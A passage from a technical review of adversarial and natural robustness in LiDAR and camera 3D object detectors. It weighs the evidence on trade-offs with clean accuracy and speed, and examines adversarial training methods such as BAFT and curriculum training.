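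The images in these tests were only 64 by 87 pixels. A nuScenes image has about 260 times as many pixels, so turning the vehicle by the same angle would probably change the image by a much larger total distance. Keeping the same guarantee would then require smaller intervals and even more runs.

The guarantee holds with 95% confidence, because 1,000 noisy copies only estimate the true percentiles. It also assumes that the inputs from any two vehicle positions within a tiny interval differ no more than the inputs from the interval's two ends. Huang and colleagues could not prove this assumption, but checked it on randomly chosen pairs of images.

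A certificate holds for every change in its defined set, whether the change arises naturally or is chosen by an attacker. But the set excludes fog, stray points and adversarial patches, and each certificate applies to only one scene. Certifying a new scene requires knowing how both sensors would record it with the vehicle at every angle. A simulator can provide this, but a car on the road has only the scan it has just recorded.

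## Whether robustness costs accuracy

Randomised smoothing has an obvious price. The car must process many noisy copies of every scan, and the noise can lower the detector's confidence. Researchers often call such costs a trade-off, but they use the word for three different claims:

- More accurate detectors are less robust.
- Training a detector to be more robust lowers its clean accuracy.
- Robust detectors are slower.

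Each claim can be true without the others. For example, a training method might lower clean accuracy even if the most accurate normally trained detectors are also the most robust.

### A proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the two goals conflict for at least one simple kind of data. Every example belongs to class +1 or class −1, with equal probability. If y is the class, the features are

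x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, x₃, … = normally distributed, with mean η × y and standard deviation 1

The first feature is strong and all the others are weak. Suppose p is 0.95, η is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. A single weak feature is almost useless, because its mean of 0.03 is small compared with its standard deviation of 1. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

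The attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is too little to turn the strong feature from 1 into −1, but it can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then point to the wrong class as reliably as they pointed to the right one. For any classifier on these data,

robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × clean error rate

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has an error rate of 1%, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

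The bound holds because some attacked examples look exactly like rare clean ones. In 5% of clean examples, the strong feature is wrong and the weak features are right. To reach 99% accuracy, a classifier must get at least four fifths of these examples right, so it must rely on the weak features when they conflict with the strong one. In 95% of attacked examples, the weak features are wrong and the strong one is right. The classifier can't distinguish these from the rare clean examples, so it relies on the weak features again and gets at least four fifths of them wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, which is 4 points less accurate on clean examples but 76 points more accurate under attack.

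The offsets that PointPillars calculates for each point may act like weak features. They presumably help on clean scans, and leaving them out made the detector much more robust to moved points. This would show a trade-off only if the version without offsets also scored lower on clean scans, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

### Does the proof apply to detectors?

One objection to the proof is that its attack changes the correct class. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) restates the example with a single weak feature, p = 0.9 and η = 3. Suppose an example of class +1 has a strong feature of −1 and a weak feature of 3, and the attacker changes the weak feature to −3. Both features now point to class −1, which is hundreds of millions of times more likely under the stated distribution. The paper therefore does not count the result as a proper adversarial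 example, though it accepts that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

This objection is weaker for object detection because the right answer depends on what is on the road. A parked car is still a car after an attacker has moved its points. If the attacker can make the car's scan identical to a scan of an empty parking space, the detector will be wrong about one of the two.

The proof therefore matters for detectors only if different scenes can produce scans within the attacker's limit of each other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) makes this argument for images. If examples of different classes are always more than twice the attacker's limit apart, an altered example is still closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. Images from different classes close enough to cause a conflict were too rare to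 appear in the test sets the paper examined. The paper concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and may arise because training methods fail to find such a classifier.

For nearby objects, a 10 cm limit on perturbations probably does not force a conflict between robustness and accuracy in 3D detection either. Suppose a car is 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, and an attacker makes it look 10 cm bigger on every side. If the detector draws its box to fit the enlarged shape, the overlap with the true box is 0.75, which still counts as a match under KITTI's rule. For a pedestrian 0.6 m wide, 0.8 m long and 1.7 m high, the overlap is 0.54, just above the threshold of 0.5.

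A distant pedestrian who returns only five points is a harder case. Moving each point by 10 cm might make the five points match those from a signpost, so that no detector could tell the two apart. A detector that is robust to this attack would either miss some pedestrians or report some signposts as pedestrians. How often this happens depends on the data, and none of these papers measured it for point clouds.

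### Are more accurate detectors less robust?

In benchmarks of natural perturbations, detectors that are more accurate on clean data also seem to be more accurate on corrupted data. Dong and colleagues found that a detector's score under corruption was "highly correlated" with its clean score. Across the ten detectors on nuScenes-C, the correlation between the two mAP scores is 0.98.

Much of that correlation is automatic. If every detector lost 15% of its score, the correlation would be perfect, even though all the detectors would be equally robust in relative terms. The ten detectors also use different sensors. Camera-only detectors score low on clean data and lose the most under corruption, which strengthens the correlation but doesn't show whether more accurate detectors of the same type are more robust.

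The share of accuracy lost is a better test, with each type of detector considered separately:

| Detectors | Most accurate on clean data | Share lost | Least accurate on clean data | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI-C, LiDAR | PV-RCNN (84.39) | 14.0% | PointPillars (78.41) | 16.5% |
| nuScenes-C, LiDAR | CenterPoint (59.28) | 16.0% | PointPillars (27.69) | 15.4% |
| nuScenes-C, cameras | BEVFormer (41.65) | 45.3% | PGD (23.19) | 53.9% |
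| nuScenes-C, both sensors | BEVFusion (68.45) | 10.8% | FUTR3D (64.17) | 11.2% |

In three of the four groups, the most accurate detector loses a smaller share of its accuracy than the least accurate one. In the fourth, it loses 0.6 percentage points more. In some other pairs, the more accurate detector also loses the larger share. On KITTI-C, for example, 3DSSD scores 80.03 on clean data and 60.55 under corruption, while PointPillars scores 78.41 and 65.48. 3DSSD's larger loss is probably due to its weakness to stray points rather than to its higher accuracy.

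On Robo3D's version of nuScenes-C, however, detectors with a higher NDS kept a smaller share of that score under corruption, though they still tended to make fewer errors. Across these benchmarks, a more accurate detector is usually the better choice in bad conditions.

### PDV and SECOND

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more accurate detectors may be less resistant to adversarial attacks. For example, PDV has the highest clean mAP of their eight detectors on KITTI, at 75.91, compared with 69.64 for SECOND. When an attacker moves points by up to 10 cm, PDV falls to 46.77 and SECOND to 49.30.

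The example depends on the distance limit, the dataset and the quality of the attack:

| Moved points | SECOND, mAP | PDV, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, clean | 69.64 | 75.91 |
| KITTI, 5 cm, own gradients | 64.03 | 67.10 |
| KITTI, 7 cm, own gradients | 59.71 | 62.02 |
| KITTI, 10 cm, own gradients | 49.30 | 46.77 |
| KITTI, 10 cm, segmentation network's perturbation | 33.5 | 46.9 |
| Waymo, clean | 59.34 | 68.64 |
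| Waymo, 10 cm, own gradients | 42.92 | 57.91 |

SECOND leads PDV in only one row. Voxel borders make SECOND's gradients misleading, so the attack in that row is weak, which probably explains the lead. Under the perturbation made on the segmentation network, PDV scores 13 points higher than SECOND. Judged by the stronger known attack on each detector, PDV is more robust, with about 37 mAP compared with 29 for SECOND.

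Removing the points chosen with PDV's gradients harms the other detectors about as much as it harms PDV, so PDV's low score under point removal is not evidence of fragility either.

The results for the eight detectors are therefore little evidence that accuracy makes a detector less robust. In their final summary, Zhang and colleagues say that clean accuracy has minimal impact on robustness, which is a more cautious conclusion than the one they draw from PDV. Among camera-only detectors, the accurate BEVFormer did badly under Zhu and colleagues' pixel attack. But in the tests by Xie, Li and colleagues, every detector scored very low under its worst attack.

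### Training on attacked scans

To see how robustness training affects a detector, researchers train the same detector with and without attacked scans, because comparing different detectors cannot show this effect.

Adversarial training looks for the detector weights θ that minimise

average over scans of max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(X + δ), G)

Here X is a scan, G is its set of true boxes, Δ is the set of permitted changes and L is the detection loss. For every scan, the inner step searches Δ for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed scan. Developers usually train on clean scans as well as attacked ones.

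Finding the worst change with a 40-step attack requires about 40 extra passes through the detector for every training step, so training takes roughly 40 times as long. To save time, Zhang and colleagues trained with a single-step attack that could move points by up to 5 cm. They then tested the detectors against a 40-step attack that could move points by up to 10 cm.

If the losses on clean and attacked scans are simply added, the larger one can dominate the training. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), which adjusts their weights. It first turns the two losses into shares that add up to 1:

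p_clean = exp(−L_clean) / (exp(−L_clean) + exp(−L_adv))

p_adv = 1 − p_clean

A larger share means that the detector finds that version of the scan easier. BAFT then gives each version the weight

w = −(1 − p)² × log(p) + 0.5

and minimises the weighted average

L_total = (w_clean × L_clean + w_adv × L_adv) / (w_clean + w_adv)

BAFT always gives more weight to whichever version of the scan currently has the higher loss. If the loss is 1 on the clean scan and 2 on the attacked one, the attacked scan receives about 70% of the weight. If the losses are equal, each receives half.

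### The cost to clean accuracy

These are the mAP scores of the eight detectors on KITTI after normal training, conventional adversarial training (AT) and BAFT, where the attack moves points:

| Detector | Clean: normal | Clean: AT | Clean: BAFT | Attacked: normal | Attacked: AT | Attacked: BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.64 | 65.62 | 70.35 | 49.30 | 84.99 | 77.27 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 74.36 | 73.19 | 76.61 | 59.67 | 69.71 | 78.42 |
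| PDV | 75.91 | 71.65 | 74.34 | 46.77 | 87.61 | 76.61 |
| Part-A² | 74.85 | 72.68 | 74.12 | 56.22 | 83.29 | 82.11 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.03 | 73.31 | 75.23 | 35.37 | 60.53 | 67.48 |
| PointPillars | 67.22 | 64.69 | 65.16 | 4.90 | 47.16 | 44.94 |
| 3DSSD | 71.48 | 69.90 | 71.33 | 13.63 | 34.67 | 31.81 |
| PointRCNN | 72.62 | 70.94 | 72.27 | 10.49 | 38.36 | 35.24 |

Conventional adversarial training lowers clean mAP for seven of the eight detectors, and by 1.9 points on average across all eight. SECOND drops from 69.64 with normal training to 65.62. BAFT raises SECOND to 70.35 and the average by 0.3 points, though it still lowers the clean scores of five detectors.

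The last three rows are the most trustworthy, because gradient attacks work well on these detectors. Adversarial training lowers their scores by 1.6 to 2.5 points on clean data and raises them by 21 to 42 points under attack. BAFT lowers clean scores by 0.2 to 2.1 points and raises scores under attack by 18 to 40. There is a trade-off, since the method that loses less on clean data also gains less under attack, but the loss is small. Tu and colleagues found a similarly small loss of 0.4 AP points when they trained PIXOR against adversarial objects on car roofs.

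BAFT's gains on clean data are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues used publicly available trained models for the normal scores where they could, so the comparison may be between downloaded detectors and ones they trained themselves. PV-RCNN's clean accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.8 points with both methods and under all three kinds of attack, which suggests that its normal version was poorly trained. SECOND's gain of 0.7 points could also come from a different training run. Retraining each detector on clean scans alone, for the same length of time, would show whether BAFT itself improves clean accuracy.

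### Why attacked scans score higher than clean ones

After adversarial training, SECOND scores 84.99 on attacked scans and 65.62 on clean ones. PDV scores 87.61 under attack, 11 points above the best clean score in the table. An attacker can always leave a scan unchanged, so a detector's worst-case score cannot be higher than its clean score. These attacks must therefore be making objects easier to detect.

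Zhang and colleagues do not explain the result. One possible explanation is label leaking, a known problem in image classifiers trained on one-step attacks. The attack uses the true boxes to decide how to move each point, so the pattern of shifts contains information about their location. During training, the detector can learn to use that pattern to find the boxes instead of learning to withstand the attack. A one-step attack makes this easier because its pattern is simple and predictable.

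The direction of the attack offers another explanation. On detectors with small voxels, Zhang and colleagues reversed the shifts because this did more harm. Based on the gradient, though, reversed shifts should lower the loss and so make objects easier to detect. They probably harmed the normally trained detectors only because they pushed points across voxel borders. If training taught the detectors to cope with these crossings, the reversed shifts would improve detection.

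Both explanations are inferences, but the results favour the reversed direction. All the detectors trained on one-step attacks, so label leaking could have affected any of them, but only voxel-based detectors score higher on attacked scans than on clean ones (SECOND, PDV and Part-A² after either method, and Voxel-RCNN after BAFT). PointPillars and the two point-based detectors do not. No detector scores higher under attack than on clean data when the attack removes points, which involves no direction of movement. Label leaking could still contribute, since the attacks on the other detectors may be strong enough to hide it.

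The same inference may explain why BAFT raised SECOND's clean score from 65.62 to 70.35 while its attacked score fell from 84.99 to 77.27. If attacked scans were also easier than clean ones during training, their loss was lower, and BAFT gave more weight to the clean scans. BAFT would then be correcting for a faulty attack instead of balancing accuracy against robustness.

In a test on PDV, simply adding the two losses gives 73.59 on clean scans and 72.48 on attacked ones, while BAFT, which adjusts their weights, gives 74.34 and 76.61. This supports that part of BAFT's design, although PDV's score under attack is one of the unreliable ones. Attacking the retrained SECOND and PDV with unreversed shifts, and with perturbations made on PointRCNN, would show how robust they really are.

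### When training fails, and when it costs nothing

The cost depends on what kind of attack the detector trains on. These are averages over the eight detectors:

| Attack | Training | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points removed (2%) | Normal | 72.1 | 45.0 |
| | AT | 72.7 | 51.2 |
| | BAFT | 74.3 | 51.3 |
| Points added (164) | Normal | 72.1 | 61.4 |
| | AT | 62.9 | 60.3 |
| | BAFT | 69.1 | 65.0 |

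Training on scans with removed points improves both the clean score and the score under attack. With BAFT, the clean score rises for every detector, by 2.2 points on average. A likely reason is that real scans often lack points, because one object hides another or a surface reflects poorly. A detector trained on scans missing their most useful points learns to recognise a car from the rest, which also helps on ordinary scans. The score under attack rises only modestly, and does not rise for 3DSSD.

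Adversarial training with added points sharply lowered the scores of two detectors. 3DSSD's clean score fell from 71.48 to 36.00 and PointRCNN's from 72.62 to 36.93. Their scores under attack also fell, from 59.23 to 35.96 and from 56.80 to 30.35. The training itself must have failed, because a trade-off would have improved robustness while reducing clean accuracy, and these detectors lost both. BAFT reduced these losses, but both detectors remained less accurate under attack than after normal training. The other six detectors lost little or no clean accuracy.

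### Does adversarial training help in natural conditions?

Attacked scans can also act as ordinary augmentation. Zhang and colleagues tested BAFT on five natural corruptions of KITTI:

- missing beams, where 32 of the LiDAR's beams return nothing
- simulated snow
- objects that lose half of their points
- random noise of about 6 cm on every point
- crosstalk, which adds stray points equal to 0.8% of the scan

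Detectors trained with BAFT reportedly did consistently better than normally trained ones. After training against an attack that removes points, SECOND improved by 3.12% with missing beams, 3.58% when objects lost points and 0.88% in snow. Its score on clean data also rose by 0.7 points, so the small gain in snow may only reflect a slightly better detector overall. The other two gains are larger than the clean gain and came on corruptions that, like the training attack, remove points.

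This agrees with the results on augmentation, where training helped most against changes that resembled the training data. It also means that improving either adversarial robustness or robustness to corruption need not reduce the other. But gains against corruption are weak evidence of resistance to a stronger attack, since even a defence that attackers have broken can help against corruption.

### Training that becomes harder over time

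Another way to limit the cost is to introduce attacks gradually, an approach called curriculum training. Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information*, minimise a loss that, leaving out a term that keeps the examples varied, has the form

L(clean) + s(t) × [ L(attacked) + λ × I(ρ; y′) ]

Here s(t), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacked scans count at time t. A second network chooses s(t) during training. The last term, I(ρ; y′), is the mutual information between the perturbation ρ and the detector's output y′, which measures how much one can learn about the perturbation from the output. This term is zero if the output does not depend on the perturbation.

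Darabi and colleagues justify the extra term with a bound:

average rise in error probability ≤ √( I(ρ; y′) / 2 )

With mutual information of 0.02, for instance, errors would rise by at most 10 percentage points. But the bound compares the output for one perturbation with the output averaged over all perturbations, not with the output for the clean scan. If an attacker always made the same harmful change, the mutual information would be zero, but the detector could still fail every time. The term may be useful in training, but it does not guarantee robustness.

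The table shows what each part contributes on KITTI, measured by AP for cars on clean scans and under the iterative fast gradient method (IFGM), an attack that moves points. TED is a newer and more accurate LiDAR detector than PointPillars.

| Training | PointPillars, clean | PointPillars, attacked | TED, clean | TED, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77.31 | 51.71 | 87.91 | 76.14 |
| Adversarial training | 79.02 | 59.53 | 88.00 | 78.38 |
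| Plus mutual information | 79.12 | 64.50 | 88.21 | 82.86 |
| Plus curriculum | 78.78 | 76.96 | 88.29 | 87.15 |

Clean accuracy for cars does not fall in any row. For pedestrians, the full method lowers TED's clean AP from 67.86 to 67.02, the largest such drop for any detector and class.

Adversarial training alone raised PointPillars' clean score in Darabi and colleagues' tests but lowered it by 2.5 points in Zhang and colleagues' tests, probably because the latter used stronger attacks. Without a defence, PointPillars keeps 67% of its car AP under Darabi and colleagues' attack, but only 7% of its mAP under Zhang and colleagues' strongest one. Darabi and colleagues also changed only the points with the most influence on the output during training. Such mild changes may work like data augmentation, while larger ones force the detector to give up useful features. The gains in robustness fit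 this explanation, since adversarial training alone added 8 points under the weaker attack and 42 under the stronger one.

The scores under attack are probably too favourable, because Darabi and colleagues did not test the detectors against projected gradient descent. In their tests on classifiers of single objects, this attack was far more damaging than IFGM. It reduced an undefended PointTransformer's score from 93.8% to 27.91%, while IFGM reduced it only to 89.58%. Encouragingly, their full method raised the score under projected gradient descent to 89.11%.

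Darabi and colleagues write that a network's output has to respond to its input to fit the training data, but the mutual-information term makes it respond less. Without a curriculum, this conflict caused some of their classifiers to forget what they had learned. The detectors in the table did not show this effect, though the curriculum greatly improved their robustness.

*INTACT* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, which trains a teacher network to find the most important points and then trains the detector on increasingly strong changes to them. With half of the points missing, PointPillars' car AP rose from 56.1 to 75.8, close to its normal score of 77.3 on clean scans. Adversarial curriculum training without the specially trained teacher reached 68.4. The results include no clean scores for the retrained detectors, so they don't show whether retraining lowered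 accuracy on clean scans. The tests also used missing points and random noise, not an attack designed against the retrained detector.

Retraining may even have raised clean accuracy in that study. With noise of 0.1 on the coordinates, the retrained CenterFormer, a transformer-based LiDAR detector, scored 77.1 for cars, while the normal version scored 75.0 on clean data. Random noise should not make cars easier to find, so either the retrained detector was probably better on clean data too, or the two scores came from different test conditions.

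Other recent work reports robustness gains without a loss of accuracy on clean data. For camera-only detection, Chung and colleagues' averaged model was more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. However, none of the 2025 and 2026 detector studies covered here reports an adversarially trained detector's accuracy both on clean data and under a strong adaptive attack. The best evidence that adversarial robustness reduces clean accuracy therefore still comes from older detectors.

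### Are robust detectors slower?

Song and colleagues argue that a detector for a car needs accuracy, low latency (a short time between a scan and the resulting boxes) and robustness. In their survey, they compare camera-only, LiDAR-only and fusion detectors on all three, using KITTI-C and nuScenes-C for robustness, and conclude that fusion detectors are the most robust.

A fusion detector processes images as well as a LiDAR scan, so its robustness requires extra computation and hardware. Song and colleagues estimate that a camera costs $100 to $1,000 and a LiDAR costs $10,000 to $100,000. Adding cameras to a car that already has a LiDAR is therefore cheap, but the benefit depends on the detector's design. The older fusion detectors that Yu and colleagues tested found nothing when the LiDAR failed.

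LiDAR-only detectors show little evidence of the trade-off between speed and robustness that Dong and colleagues suggest. PointPillars, which is built for speed, lost 16.5% of its accuracy on KITTI-C, only slightly more than PointRCNN's 15.9%. On nuScenes-C, it lost slightly less than the slower CenterPoint. The other fast detector, 3DSSD, lost much more, but probably because of its weakness to stray points rather than its speed.

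Zhang and colleagues conclude that network size does not significantly affect robustness. In their tests, the three detectors most vulnerable to moved points were also the smallest, with 2.6 to 4.8 million parameters. But SECOND is only slightly larger, at 5.3 million, and kept far more of its score. Part-A² has 63.8 million parameters, twelve times as many as SECOND, but its lowest mAP ratio was only 2 percentage points higher.

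Whether a defence slows the detector depends on whether it is applied during development or while the detector runs. Adversarial training and BAFT change only the weights, so they add development time but leave the finished detector's speed unchanged. Rotating the scan takes very little time, but smoothing with 100 noisy copies takes 100 times as much computation for every scan. Some designs fall between these extremes. For example, SOLOFusion uses past frames, which help when cameras fail but have to be stored and processed.

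Latency also affects safety, but these robustness scores leave it out. At 60 km/h, a car moves 0.3 m in the time PointPillars takes to process one scan at 62 scans a second, 0.8 m in the time SECOND takes, and 3.8 m in the time VoxelNet takes. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C compare each box with the object's position at the time of the scan, so a slow detector is not penalized for the distance the car travels before the box is ready.
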